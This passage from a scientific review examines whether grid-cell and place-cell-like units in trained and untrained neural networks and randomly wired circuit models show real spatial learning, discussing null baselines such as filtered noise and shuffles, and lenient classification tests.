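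A small square arena also favours certain patterns. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues point out in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, an earlier paper on trained networks, that a finite box limits which waves can make up a map. In the simplest version, only waves that complete a whole number of cycles along each side fit. Three of these are the wave with two cycles across and none up, the wave with one across and two up, and the mirror image of that second wave. They have nearly equal wavelengths and their directions are 63, 53 and 63 degrees apart, so adding them in equal amounts makes a slightly distorted hexagonal lattice. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues write that such a coincidence can produce hexagonal grids "accidentally", and they compare the result to the maps that Banino and colleagues found. All three waves also lie within the range of Sorscher and colleagues' later noise,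 so some noise maps will consist mostly of this combination.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. If the size and shape of the room produce a lattice, the lattice should change in a different room, but real grid cells keep their pattern in familiar rooms of different sizes.

### Trained networks compared with noise

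Banino and colleagues' threshold of 0.37 lets about 5% of maps with shuffled fields pass. About 26 of their 512 units should therefore have passed by chance, but 129 (25%) did.

Sorscher and colleagues compared these units with low-pass filtered noise instead and found that the units' grid scores were no higher. They describe the maps as "smooth and random". They also compared the 25 most grid-like units with the 25 most grid-like cells from two sets of animal recordings. Only the recorded cells had regular hexagonal fields. This is a fair way to choose examples, since the best 25 of several hundred noise maps would also look more orderly than average.

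The two null distributions probably differ because a field shuffle places each field independently, which leaves clusters and gaps. In a smooth map, peaks cannot lie very close together because there must be a dip between them. They are therefore more evenly spaced than shuffled fields, which makes hexagonal arrangements more likely. As a result, a unit can have a higher grid score than the shuffled fields just because its map is smooth.

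Given this comparison, the 25% figure no longer supports the claim that the network had learned a lattice. The comparison does not call into question the network's ability to track position. But it gives another reason to doubt that the agent in the silencing experiment relied on a lattice, since noise reaches the same scores as the silenced units.

Sorscher and colleagues found similar evidence when they removed one wall of the arena and let the simulated animal walk out. A lattice should continue beyond the old wall, with new fields at the expected places, but in Banino and colleagues' network, the units' activity usually stayed at the values it had at the boundary.

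Trained networks can have higher grid scores than filtered noise. Sorscher and colleagues trained a simpler recurrent network and replaced its response curve, which allowed negative activity, with a rectifier. Many units then developed regular hexagonal maps, and the whole distribution of grid scores moved upwards. The result also depended on the training target, which required each output unit to be active at its own place and suppressed in a ring around it.

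As part of a sweep of more than 11,000 networks, Schaeffer and colleagues compared networks trained on several such targets with filtered noise. With a Gaussian target, each output unit is trained to produce a bump of activity around one place. A difference-of-Gaussians target subtracts a wider bump, which creates the suppressed ring. A difference-of-softmaxes target is almost the same, except that each set of bumps is first scaled so that the activities of all output units add up to one. The researchers made the noise by filtering random values and setting everything below a threshold to zero. Networks with Gaussian targets and most of those with difference-of-Gaussians targets scored about as high as the noise or lower. Networks with a well-chosen difference-of-softmaxes target scored clearly higher.

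In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues tested Gaussian targets more thoroughly, varying the width of the target bumps from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm. The sweep covered more than 177,000 units, according to their conference poster. They drew noise values uniformly between −1 and 1, smoothed them to a range of widths, and rectified them to match networks with rectified units. As a positive control, they used networks with a difference-of-softmaxes target 12 cm wide.

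The comparison uses whole distributions of grid scores, which is more informative than counting units above one threshold. Each curve shows the fraction of units that exceed each possible score. If one curve lies above another everywhere, the first group has a larger fraction of high-scoring units at any threshold. The noise curves lay above those of the Gaussian-target networks at almost every smoothing width. The curve for the positive control lay above most of the noise curves, and the gap was clearest among the highest scores.

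Even the positive control did not outscore the noise at every width, so the result of the comparison depends on the width chosen. Very fine noise has too many peaks to score well, so it is much easier to outscore than noise with three to six peaks. A researcher can avoid picking a width that favours a particular result by testing many widths, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, or by matching the noise to the network. Matching requires measuring how quickly the correlation falls with distance in the network's own maps.

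A network can also score below noise because it has a regular pattern of the wrong kind, such as a square lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also used a score for symmetry under 90-degree rotation. They applied it to networks whose units could have negative activity, where Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts square lattices. Networks trained on Gaussian targets again scored no better than filtered noise.

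Noise also matters for criteria that count a whole network as a success if one unit passes. If one noise map in a thousand scored above 0.8, a network of 4,096 units with independent random maps would have a 98% chance of containing at least one such unit. Schaeffer and colleagues used a one-unit criterion to be generous to the networks they were criticising, but a study that wants to show that grid cells have emerged needs a stricter one.

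### Shuffled recordings

Researchers who record from animals usually use time shifts, as Skaggs and colleagues did for spatial information, and rarely use filtered noise. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* shifted each cell's activity by at least 30 seconds, moved whatever ran past the end of the session to its beginning, then rebuilt and scored the map. This was repeated 1,000 times per cell. Some studies pool the scores from all cells' shuffled data to get one threshold. In *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, the 95th percentile of 115,000 such scores was 0.468.

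After a long time shift, each bin contains activity from moments when the animal was somewhere else. Most of the spatial pattern averages out, but the faint pattern that remains still gets a score because correlations ignore its strength. The shifted maps are therefore a kind of noise themselves. They are usually rougher than the original map, because neighbouring bins draw their values from partly different trips through the arena. As a result, a unit with a smooth random map can outscore its own shifted versions more often than the intended one time in twenty. *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* rejects time shifts for a related reason. It calls them "appropriate only to test whether a cell has significant spatial tuning", and instead resamples each cell's spikes to check that its grid pattern is stable.

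A second session does not filter out artificial units that pass by chance. *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* required a cell to score higher than 95% of its shifted versions in two separate sessions. If the scores came from independent noise, only one cell in 400 would pass both times. But a unit with fixed random weights and stable inputs has the same map in both sessions, so if it passes once by chance, it will almost certainly pass again.

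*A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models* also uses a time shuffle, but on a model of concept learning whose units respond to an agent's location. The researchers shuffled the activations in time, moving each at least 20 trials from its original position, then smoothed the map with a kernel of standard deviation 1. They repeated this 500 times for each of 200 simulations and cautiously used the highest of the 200 resulting thresholds. But shuffling individual moments also destroys the smoothness that comes from the agent's continuous movement. Apart from the light smoothing, the shuffled maps contain nearly independent values, so this test resembles a comparison with very fine noise.

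A field shuffle keeps more of the original map but works less well when there are few fields. *Subicular neurons encode concave and convex geometries* tested both a field shuffle and a time shift for identifying neurons that fire in the corners of an enclosure. The results were similar overall, but the paper used the time shift because the field shuffle tended to accept neurons with few fields, such as a neuron whose only field happened to lie in a corner.

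Units with few fields pose a different problem for grid scores, because three shuffled fields often land in a rough triangle. Units with three fields should therefore have a higher threshold than units with many. Banino and colleagues averaged the thresholds over all units, which would make the test too easy for units with few fields and too hard for the others.

| Null distribution | What it keeps | What a high grid score rules out |
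|---|---|---|
| Time shift | The unit's activity over time and the animal's path | A map with no stable link to position |
| Field shuffle | The number and shape of the fields | Fields placed independently of one another |
| Filtered noise | The smoothness of the map, if the width matches | A smooth map with no lattice |

Network maps and noise also have to be scored with the same set of rings. The calcium-imaging study scored every map, including its shuffled maps, with rings of many sizes and kept the highest result, which tends to raise the scores. Comparing a network scored this way with noise scored using a single ring would make the network look better than it is.

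### Grid scores before training

These comparisons use noise as the baseline for trained networks, rather than the same networks before training. Cueva and Wei came closest to a direct measurement by tracking their units through training, and their results suggest that the lattices were absent at the start. The case against the grid score therefore relies mainly on noise, which shows that a map can pass the grid-score threshold without a lattice. This evidence does not establish that untrained recurrent networks contain many units that pass.

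Recurrent networks that receive velocity may give a different result. Schaeffer and colleagues note that these networks' activity becomes a function of position only during training. Any weak tuning to the walls before then should get a low grid score, because a band of activity along one wall has no six-fold symmetry.

Away from the walls, the map should be nearly flat, but random differences between visits leave small fluctuations that can score as high as a strong pattern. A walk four times as long halves the fluctuations, but it does not lower their grid scores until the tuning near the walls becomes the stronger part of the map. Before scoring an untrained recurrent network, researchers should check that each unit's maps from the two halves of the walk are similar. Otherwise, a high score may come from the particular walk rather than the random weights.

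## Untrained image-recognition networks in a virtual room

The most direct report of place-like units in untrained networks is *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024). Luo and colleagues took pictures throughout a simulated laboratory and fed them to object-recognition networks, some trained on photographs and others still with their random initial weights. They report that both kinds contain units that pass tests for place, head-direction and border cells, and that a simple decoder can estimate the camera's position from either kind. They conclude that such units are inevitable in complex networks and superfluous for representing space. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second, although most of the published measurements on untrained networks concern decoding, not individual units.

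### The room and the networks

Luo and colleagues built the room as a virtual laboratory in Unity, a program for making video games. The room measures 6.29 by 10.81 units, but the simulated agent can only move within a square with sides of 2 units, about 6% of the floor. The square contains a 17 by 17 grid of 289 positions, spaced an eighth of a unit apart. At each position the agent turns and takes 24 pictures, 15 degrees apart, for a total of 6,936.

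Because the square is small compared with the room, the view changes slowly as the agent moves. One wall of the laboratory is 2.8 units from the square's centre. If the agent stands at the centre facing an object on that wall and steps sideways to the next position, the object shifts by about 2.6 degrees. If the agent walks sideways across the whole square through the centre, the object shifts by 39 degrees. Inputs that vary this smoothly give random units compact fields. Luo and colleagues expected decoding to work because of "the inherent continuity of perception".

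They tested two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The convolutional networks slide the same small filters over the whole picture. The transformer cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and lets every patch influence every other. All three process each picture separately, with no velocity or heading input and no memory of earlier pictures. A unit therefore always responds the same way at a given position and heading, whereas the response of a unit in an untrained recurrent network also depends on how the agent got there.

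The trained versions had learned to name objects in photographs but had no training in the virtual room. Their place-like units could come partly from learning about objects, but not from learning about this room or about navigation. The untrained versions had no training of any kind.

### Decoding position from random weights

The decoder is a linear regression that estimates four numbers: the agent's two coordinates, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall of the square. It computes each number by multiplying every unit's activity by a coefficient and adding up the results. Training adjusts these coefficients, with a penalty on large ones, but not the network. In the main comparison, the decoder was trained on all the views from 30% of the positions (about 87) and tested on views from the other 202.

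Luo and colleagues express errors in position as a fraction of the square's side, so an error of 0.05 is a tenth of a unit. They compare the decoder with two strategies that ignore the picture. One is to guess at random, and the other is to give the same answer every time, which is the centre of the square for position, 90 degrees for heading, and the centre's distance to the wall for wall distance. If the error in position is the straight-line distance to the true position, the average error is about 0.41 for always guessing the centre and a little over 0.5 for guessing at random.

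The paper plots the decoder's errors without listing their values, but it describes how they compare.

| Network | Trained on photographs | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Better than both baselines; deeper layers mostly more accurate, except the penultimate one | Better than both baselines, but less accurate than the trained version |
| ResNet-50 | Better than both baselines; middle and late layers more accurate than early ones | Better than both baselines in every layer |
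| ViT-B/16 | Much better than both baselines; all layers similar | Better than both baselines; all layers similar |

Training VGG-16 on photographs made position easier to decode, and only this improvement can be credited to learning. Its size is uncertain, both because of the missing numbers and because the paper does not report results for several seeds. The confidence intervals come from resampling positions in the square, so they show how much the error varies from place to place but not how much it would vary with different random weights.

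The phrase "unseen positions" also makes the decoding task sound harder than it is. With 30% of the grid used for training, about 94% of the remaining positions away from the edge have at least one training position among their eight neighbours. A program with no neural network could find the most similar training picture and report where the agent took it. If that picture always came from the nearest training position, the average error would be about 7% of the square's side.

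The decoder also has more coefficients than training examples, because the penultimate layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 units and the training set contains only about 2,090 pictures. The penalty on large coefficients makes the decoder less likely to merely memorise the examples, and its error at the test positions shows whether it has. But so many weakly informative units can together give a good estimate of position even if none of them resembles a place cell.

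### The missing comparison with raw pixels

If a linear decoder reading the network's activity estimates position better than a strategy that ignores the picture, then the picture contains information about position and the network preserves at least some of it. The network may not have contributed anything to that result. An untrained network is a fixed function of the picture, so it cannot add information about position that the picture lacks, though it can make that information easier or harder for a linear decoder to use.

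Researchers could measure this contribution by training the same decoder directly on the pixels. A greyscale picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, the same number as VGG-16's penultimate layer, so the two decoders would have equally many coefficients. If they did equally well, the decoding result would mainly reflect the room and the camera. If the decoder using the random network did better, the network's nonlinear responses would have made position easier to read out. This is possible because a pixel's brightness rarely changes in proportion to distance.

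Luo and colleagues' explanation of their results depends on this comparison. They find the untrained transformer especially striking because it lacks the built-in filters of a convolutional network, and they credit its success to computational complexity. But the transformer, ViT-B/16, still applies the same weights to every patch, and each layer adds its input to its output. Much of the original picture can therefore pass through the random layers in a form that a linear decoder can use, and a decoder applied to a late layer may be using little more than that picture.

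An analyst could apply the same control to individual units by treating each pixel as a unit, averaging its brightness over the 24 views at each position and running the place-cell test on the resulting map. Brightness also changes gradually with position, so many pixels might pass. If they did, place-like maps would not require a network, and complexity would be the wrong explanation for them.

How impressive a result looks can depend on whether the baseline uses the pictures. *Automated mapping of virtual environments with visual predictive coding* (2023) compares a network trained to predict upcoming views with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a picture and reconstruct it. The distances between internal states captured 0.627 bits of spatial information in the predictive network and 0.227 bits in the autoencoder. Prediction therefore added spatial information beyond the similarity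 of the pictures, though about a third of the total was available without it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, since both networks were trained, but it is more demanding than a comparison with guesses that ignore the picture.

### Which units count as place-like

To classify units, Luo and colleagues first average each one's activity over the 24 headings at every position, which gives a map of 289 bins. They count a region of the map as a place field if it covers at least 10 bins and at most half of the arena. This rule comes from Tanni, de Cothi and Barry's *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population correspond to rate* (2022), a study of rats in large enclosures. They measure head-direction tuning by the vector length over the 24 headings. For border tuning, they compare a unit's mean activity within three bins of a wall with its mean activity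 in the centre, and require a score above 0.5.

In trained VGG-16, many units in every layer passed at least one of these tests. Most showed mixed selectivity, and a large group combined place and direction tuning. The paper shows the proportions as pie charts and does not give percentages in the text.

The paper gives less evidence about units in untrained networks than about decoding from those networks. The abstract states that networks with random weights "contained such units", and the reply to the reviewers repeats the claim. The paper plots decoding errors for all three untrained networks, but it labels none of its charts of unit types as untrained. So it reports that place-like units exist without training, but not how common they are or whether training makes them more common. The claim is plausible, because the theory of random networks predicts such units when the input is smooth.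 Other kinds of selectivity also appear without training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, for example, reports face-selective units in a network with random connections.

### How easily a smooth map passes

The size limits allow a field to cover from 3.5% to 50% of the floor. The paper sets no minimum for spatial information and no maximum number of fields. It also does not state how active a bin must be to belong to a field, though this threshold can determine whether a unit passes.

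If a unit's activity rises steadily from zero at one wall to its maximum at the opposite wall, whether it has a place field depends on the analyst's threshold. When the analyst marks every bin above half of the maximum, the marked region fills eight of the 17 columns, or 47% of the arena, and counts as a place field. With a threshold of 30%, the region fills 12 columns and does not count as a place field. The unit's spatial information is only about 0.3 bits, far less than that of a clear place cell.

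Random maps also pass easily. A random unit whose length scale is a tenth of the arena's side has about six fields above 30% of its maximum. On this grid, those fields cover about 61 bins in total, or 10 each on average. The unit fails only if every field is smaller than 10 bins, which would require at least seven fields. About 6% of units fail if field areas follow an exponential distribution, though this is only a rough guide at such a low cutoff. Most of the units that pass would exceed Wang, Morris and colleagues' limit on the number of fields.

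Smoother maps, which have one or two broad fields, also pass the test. It therefore rejects finely speckled or nearly flat maps and accepts most others.

The border test is similarly lenient. On a 17 by 17 grid, 168 of the 289 bins, or 58%, are within three bins of a wall. In the usual form of the score, a value of 0.5 requires the mean activity along the wall to be three times the mean in the centre. A unit active only in the centre and one wall's three-bin strip passes if at least 56% of its activity is in the strip. A single round field close to a wall can therefore pass without extending along the wall.

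Another problem is that a unit can count as both place-like and directional when it responds only to a single object. Suppose a unit is active only when a poster on the laboratory wall is in view. If the poster is visible at six neighbouring headings out of 24, the unit's vector length is 0.90, far above Banino and colleagues' threshold. The poster's bearing changes little across the small square, so the unit prefers roughly the same direction everywhere. The unit is also more active where the poster appears at a particular size or angle, so its activity map can contain a field even after averaging over headings.

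*Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric* used a stricter test, with a separate map for each of six head directions. It defined a unit's field as the area where activity was at least 15% of its peak. A unit counted as a place cell only if its field covered less than half of the environment and the field's centre moved by no more than 5% of the arena's size between directions. The poster unit would fail this test because it has no field when the agent faces away.

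Experimenters can also check whether a field lasts. In *Spatial representations of place cells in darkness are supported by path integration*, a field could cover up to 60% of the arena, an even looser limit than Luo and colleagues', but the experimenters recorded each candidate cell two or three more times that day and at least once the next day to verify its stability. This check is useful for a living neuron, whose activity may drift, but a unit with fixed weights would always pass it in an unchanged room.

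A comparison of trained and untrained networks would be more convincing if several tests for place cells agreed, because a count from a single test can mislead. *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* compared methods on simulated and recorded cells. From the simulations, the researchers expected a method based on stability to find more place cells in real recordings than methods based on peak activity or spatial information, but it found significantly fewer.

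### Removing the most place-like units

Luo and colleagues next tested whether decoding depends on the units that pass the tests. They ranked units by highest activity in a place field, number of place fields, strength of direction tuning or strength of border tuning. They then removed the top-ranked units, trained a new decoder on the rest and measured its error on the matching task, such as decoding position for place-like units. They repeated this while removing larger fractions of units, and compared each result with the error after removing the same number of random units.

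Removing the highest-ranked units had little effect, even when they made up a large share of the layer, and removing random units had a similar effect. Luo and colleagues also removed the units with the largest coefficients in the original decoder. This increased the error much more, and the error grew with the number of units removed, though decoding still worked at high removal rates. The procedure can therefore detect the loss of important units.

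The main result is good evidence that information about position is spread widely across the network. It doesn't show that the place-like units contributed nothing to the original decoder, because a new decoder was trained after each removal and could rely on other units that carry the same information. Setting the removed units to zero while keeping the original coefficients would test how much the original decoder used them. Luo and colleagues call the removals "lesions" in their conference paper, but an animal with a brain lesion doesn't have a new decoder fitted to its remaining neurons before it is tested.

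Redundancy alone could produce the result. Suppose 1,000 units each indicate position with independent errors of equal size, and a decoder averages them. Removing any 100 units raises the error by about 5%, and removing any 500 raises it by 41%, whatever their maps look like. Each unit improves the estimate even though the decoder can work without it, so the experiment could not show that a particular type of unit is useless.

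Some of the rankings are also poor measures of how place-like a unit is. Ranking by number of fields favours units with many fields, but a classic place cell has only one or a few. Ranking by highest activity favours units that, in a random network, may simply have large incoming weights. And because so many units pass at least one test, removing the top-ranked ones can leave many others that are tuned to space. A stricter analysis would be to remove every unit that passes at least one test and check whether the remaining units still support decoding.

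The published plots of these removals come from networks trained for object recognition. They suggest that units with high place scores have no special role in those networks, but they don't show whether the same is true in random networks. Luo and colleagues also found no clear relationship across layers between the mix of unit types and decoding accuracy. This is consistent with their view, but layers also differ in many other ways, including the number of units and how much detail of the picture they keep.

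### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* in August 2024 with an editorial assessment, three anonymous reviews and a provisional reply. The assessment rated the findings "important" but the evidence for the conclusion "incomplete". In the reply, Luo and colleagues answered most of the objections about the brain by arguing that they were offering a null model, which shows what to expect without any spatial system, and not a model of how the brain works.

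The third reviewer argued that place-like units that ignore heading would be the most convincing evidence, but these were a small minority in the network. The examples in the paper were also more weakly tuned than real place cells. Under the null-model argument, the units need not match the brain in every respect. The argument is a weaker answer to the complaint that the tests were too lenient, because a null model discredits a test only if it passes that test, and Luo and colleagues did not show that random networks pass stricter tests.

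The same reviewer raised similar doubts about the other unit types. The network's head-direction units responded unevenly across the arena, whereas most head-direction cells in the brain depend only weakly on place. When an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, the preferred directions of the brain's head-direction cells also rotate together, including those that face away from the landmark. It is not obvious why units that respond separately to features in a picture would do this. The network's border units also often preferred a particular heading, as if they responded to a wall seen from one angle.

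The first reviewer worried that the results depended on the particular room used. The low walls around the square appeared to have strong, distinctive features, which might let simple visual filters identify each position. Luo and colleagues replied that they had tested several architectures and several decoding tasks, and predicted that the findings would hold in other rooms. Testing more architectures cannot confirm this, because all of them were tested in the same room. The theory of random maps partly supports the prediction, but it also implies that the number and size of fields will depend on how quickly the view changes.

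The first reviewer noted that place cells and head-direction cells can stay active in the dark. In a completely dark virtual room, all the pictures would be identical, so every unit in the network would have a flat map. Luo and colleagues replied that they would not expect an object-recognition network to explain everything about spatial cognition. This reply fairly defends their main warning, since a test that random networks pass in a lit room is weak evidence of learning even if they fail it in the dark. But a recording in darkness can still rule out their null model as a full explanation of a real cell.

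The most important objection came from the third reviewer, who argued that showing a null model exists isn't enough to draw conclusions about the brain, and that researchers must also show that the recordings are quantitatively no better than the null. Luo and colleagues agreed that such comparisons are needed but placed the burden of proof on those who claim a special role for a cell type. Someone who claims that a network learned its place-like units does have to rule out an untrained network first. But a claim that place cells are superfluous in the brain also needs evidence from the brain, and the paper doesn't include a quantitative comparison with recordings.

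Tanni and colleagues built a virtual copy of their largest enclosure and found that the rats' place-cell activity changed across the floor at a rate that matched the change in the visual scene. Place fields were small and numerous near the walls and larger in the interior. Researchers could run an untrained network through the same virtual enclosure and compare its field sizes with the rats'. If the network showed the same pattern, smooth visual input might be enough to explain it.

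A second approach separates the effects of vision and position on each cell. *A framework for disentangling spatial and visual neural representations* (2025) applied it to the primary visual cortex of mice running along a corridor. The researchers first fitted each neuron's activity using vision and running speed, then tested whether adding position improved the fit. It did for 76 of 367 neurons, about 20%. An untrained image network would be a good check on this method, because the image fully determines its activity. Any unit whose fit improved with position would be a false positive, caused by an incomplete description of the image.

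The second reviewer asked why the study did not include grid cells. Luo and colleagues did not answer this in their provisional reply, and the study provides no evidence about grid scores in untrained networks. The reviewer also suggested that training a decoder on position effectively turned the image network into a spatial one. Luo and colleagues replied that neuroscientists routinely use linear decoders to measure what a population of neurons represents, and that decoding also worked with untrained networks. The objection does not affect the unit counts, since the network's weights were fixed and units were classified without the decoder.

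The same reviewer recommended trying a form of learning without position labels, and an earlier model had already done something close to this. In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) trained a network on near-natural views to find features that change slowly over time, then made its output sparse, so that few units were active at once. Depending on how the simulated animal moved, the units came to resemble place cells, head-direction cells or cells tuned to what the animal was looking at. Movement cannot have this effect on Luo and colleagues' random networks, which learn nothing from the order of the pictures. Comparing the two kinds of model in the same room would show how much this learning sharpens the fields.

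The third reviewer also disputed the word "superfluous", pointing out that accurate decoding is not the same as navigation. Testing the tuned units' role would require giving the network a navigation task and then removing those units. The reviewer added that "place cell" describes where a cell fires and need not imply a function. On that reading, finding place-like units in a random network does not discredit the name, but it does mean that calling a cell a place cell is poor evidence of what the cell is for.

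In their reply, Luo and colleagues said they planned to blur the pictures to approximate rodent vision, vary the room, and test for remapping, the change in place fields when an animal's surroundings change. eLife labels *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* "Not revised". CiNet's page *Robert Mok*, about one of the three researchers, lists work from November 2026 but still links only to the reviewed preprint of this study. No other group appears to have published a replication.

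## Randomly wired circuit models that produce place fields before learning

Simulated brain circuits can also have place fields before any learning. Their inputs are much simpler than camera pictures, so modellers can change the input, the wiring or the threshold one at a time to see how each affects the fields. Modellers usually choose a wiring pattern and draw only the individual connections within it at random.

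### A network of random clusters

Breffle, Germaine and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay*, simulated 375 excitatory and 125 inhibitory neurons as a model of CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose neurons strongly excite one another. They randomly assigned each excitatory neuron to one of 15 clusters, then added some neurons to further clusters until the average neuron belonged to 1.25. Each cluster had about 31 neurons. Excitatory neurons could connect only if they shared a cluster, so reaching the target of 8% of all possible excitatory connections required about 80% of the possible connections within each cluster. Connections to and from inhibitory neurons did not depend on clusters and existed with a probability of 0.25.

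The simulated animal ran along a straight 1 m track, and each excitatory neuron received three streams of random spikes. The rate of one stream was highest at the left end of the track and fell steadily to zero at the right end, and a second stream did the reverse. The third had the same rate everywhere and identified the environment. The program drew the strength of each stream separately for each neuron. The location signals peaked only at the ends of the track, and no connection changed during the simulation.

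However, the inputs were not entirely independent of the wiring, because Breffle and colleagues gave each cluster a preference for one end of the track, which changed the strength of its neurons' location inputs by up to 4%. A single neuron's two location inputs average 72 picosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), and their strengths typically differ by about 7 by chance and by about 3.5 because of the cluster's preference. Averaged over 31 neurons, the chance differences mostly cancel, leaving about 1.3, while the 3.5 from the shared preference remains. Most of a whole cluster's spatial signal therefore comes from a preference that the modellers added, although they assigned it at random for each environment.

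Breffle and colleagues generated 10 networks at this setting, each with its own random connections and input strengths. Together, the networks had place fields along the whole track.

### Fields away from the ends of the track

A neuron in this model needs input from other neurons in the network to have a reliable field in the middle of the track. The average strength of its external input changes linearly from one end of the track to the other, so with this input alone, a threshold would leave the neuron active at one end, everywhere or nowhere.

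In principle, competition between neurons is enough to produce place fields. Suppose neuron A's input falls linearly from 10 to 8 along the track, neuron B's rises linearly from 8 to 10, and neuron C's is 9.5 everywhere. If inhibition silences every neuron except the one with the strongest input, A is active in the first quarter of the track, B in the last quarter, and C in the half between them. C has a place field even though its input never changes. In the full network, neurons in the same cluster also excite one another, which can amplify a small advantage.

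A simulation without recurrent connections would test this explanation directly, but the main text does not include one. Breffle and colleagues did vary the clustering, and found that with fewer clusters and less overlap between them, the fields had higher peak rates, covered less of the track and carried more spatial information. But less overlap also spread the fields less evenly, leaving fewer in the central third of the track.

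The inputs determine which field a neuron has in each environment. To simulate a second environment, the researchers changed the input strengths and kept the recurrent connections the same. The population's place fields in the two environments were almost uncorrelated.

### Comparison with rats on a new track

Breffle and colleagues compared the simulated fields with recordings from six rats on their first run of a W-shaped track. They measured each field's peak rate, spatial information and the share of the track where activity stayed below a quarter of the peak, which is larger for smaller fields. They describe the simulated and recorded distributions as "qualitatively similar (but not quantitatively identical)". The comparison is loose because the model's track was straight and the recordings came from CA1, a neighbouring region with few recurrent connections. All three measures also changed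 with the amount of clustering in the model, so the similarity depends partly on the level chosen.

The test for a place cell was also lenient, requiring only a peak above 3 spikes per second on the neuron's smoothed rate map. The animal ran the track five times in each direction, taking 2 seconds each time, so it spent a total of 0.2 seconds in each 2 cm bin per direction. A single spike therefore counted as 5 spikes per second in its bin, or about 1 after smoothing with a 4 cm kernel. Three or four spikes close together could be enough to pass.

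Chance spikes are still unlikely to explain most of the fields. Leftward and rightward runs in the same environment had separate random spikes, yet their maps were highly correlated. Accidental clumps of spikes would not keep appearing in the same places.

### Preplay

During sleep, place cells sometimes fire in rapid sequences that match the order of their fields along a path. If the animal has recently taken that path, the sequence is called replay. In preplay, the sequence matches a path through an environment the animal has not yet seen. Breffle and colleagues found preplay in their network too, which has no stored map of any environment, even though preplay seems to require a map that exists before the experience.

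The researchers simulated sleep by switching off the location inputs, which also removed the clusters' preferences for one end of the track. Random spikes occasionally set off bursts of activity across the network. For each 10 ms of a burst, a decoder estimated a position from the neurons' place fields on the track. They then measured how closely the estimated positions followed a straight line over time, in either direction, and compared the result with that for the same bursts with their 10 ms steps shuffled.

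The real bursts followed straight paths more closely than the shuffled ones did. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.29 in the model but only 0.078 in the rats, which were recorded asleep before their first run. Both differences were statistically significant.

Clustering produces these sequences because activity spreads more easily within a cluster than between clusters. A few spikes excite the rest of a densely connected cluster, and neurons that belong to two clusters then pass the activity on. Neurons in one cluster tend to have fields in similar places, so the decoded position stays in one area briefly and then moves to another. If the clusters overlap too much, many become active together and the decoded positions scatter, but with too little overlap the burst stays in one cluster and the position hardly moves.

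Breffle and colleagues tested this by swapping the identities of neurons before decoding. Preplay disappeared when they shuffled identities across the whole network. It weakened but remained significant when they swapped neurons that shared a cluster, and did not change detectably when they swapped just the neurons that belonged to only one cluster. Knowing which cluster is active is therefore enough to decode a path.

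Preplay does not require the network to store the order of the clusters either. When three clusters were active in turn, their order matched the track no more often than chance. A burst that passes through two clusters with fields in different places always moves in a single direction, and one that passes through three in random order does so a third of the time. Preplay was slightly weaker in bursts with more active clusters. The same bursts also gave significant paths in both simulated environments. A sequence that matches a future track is therefore no better evidence of a learned map than a place field is.

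Preplay still occurred with three location signals instead of two, or with signals that changed in steps. It was impaired when the signals were only on or off, when the clusters had no preference for either end, and when the clusters overlapped more. These tests show what preplay depends on, but not which of these features the place fields need.

### Random sums of grid cells

Other models start from grid cells, which provide much of the hippocampus's spatial input. Early versions produced place fields by selecting these inputs carefully. According to *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*, a review, fewer than 50 grid cells with different spacings and orientations can produce a single place field if their lattices line up at one point. With more varied alignment, no dominant field appeared. Another review, *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?*, describes models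 that give the most influence to grid cells with a firing field near the place field, by setting the weights by hand, learning them or relying on competition between neurons.

Competition between neurons can produce place fields even if each neuron's grid-cell inputs are chosen at random. One such model simulates granule cells, the main neurons of the dentate gyrus, which is the hippocampus's input region. Each granule cell adds up inputs from 1,200 grid cells, chosen at random from 10,000 simulated ones. Adding many inputs flattens the total because their peaks and troughs partly cancel. If all inputs have equal strength, the sum of 1,200 varies half as much relative to its mean as the sum of 300. The modellers therefore gave the connections unequal strengths, based on real synapses whose sizes differ up to 20-fold, and the strongest connections made the total more uneven again.

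Inhibition then acts as a threshold that depends on the other neurons. At each position, only cells with excitation within 10% of the population's highest are active. A granule cell therefore has a field where it is more excited than most of its competitors, which may not be where its own excitation is highest.

The modellers changed this 10% margin without changing the inputs or the wiring. The last column of the table combines the other results to estimate how much of the population is active at a typical point in the 1 m square arena.

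| Margin below the most excited cell | Fields per cell with a field | Mean field size | Cells with a field | Cells active at a typical point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 367 cm² | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 627 cm² | 25% | 2.4% |
| 15% | 2.1 | 1,311 cm² | 74.5% | 20% |

The threshold alone can therefore turn a population with almost no place cells into one where most cells have a field. The modellers estimated the 10% margin from how quickly inhibition follows a spike. The recorded granule cells they used for comparison had 2.2 fields of 667 cm² on average, but the sample was very small. *From grid cells to place cells with realistic field sizes* (Neher, Azizi and Cheng, 2017) cites other recordings from the dentate gyrus with fields smaller than 120 cm², so how well the model agrees with the brain depends on which recordings one uses.

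The strength of a cell's connections affects whether it has a place field. The modellers simulated a second environment by rearranging the grid cells' firing patterns. When the granule cells kept their connection strengths, 63.5% of those active in one environment were also active in the other. With newly drawn strengths, 22.1% were, about the overlap expected if the two environments were unrelated.

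A single neuron's threshold may also be enough to produce a place field. *Spatiotemporally random and diverse grid cell spike patterns contribute to the transformation* describes a detailed simulation of one hippocampal neuron with inputs from 250 randomly selected grid cells. The summed inputs could produce a place field without competition from other simulated place cells.

### Traces of the grid

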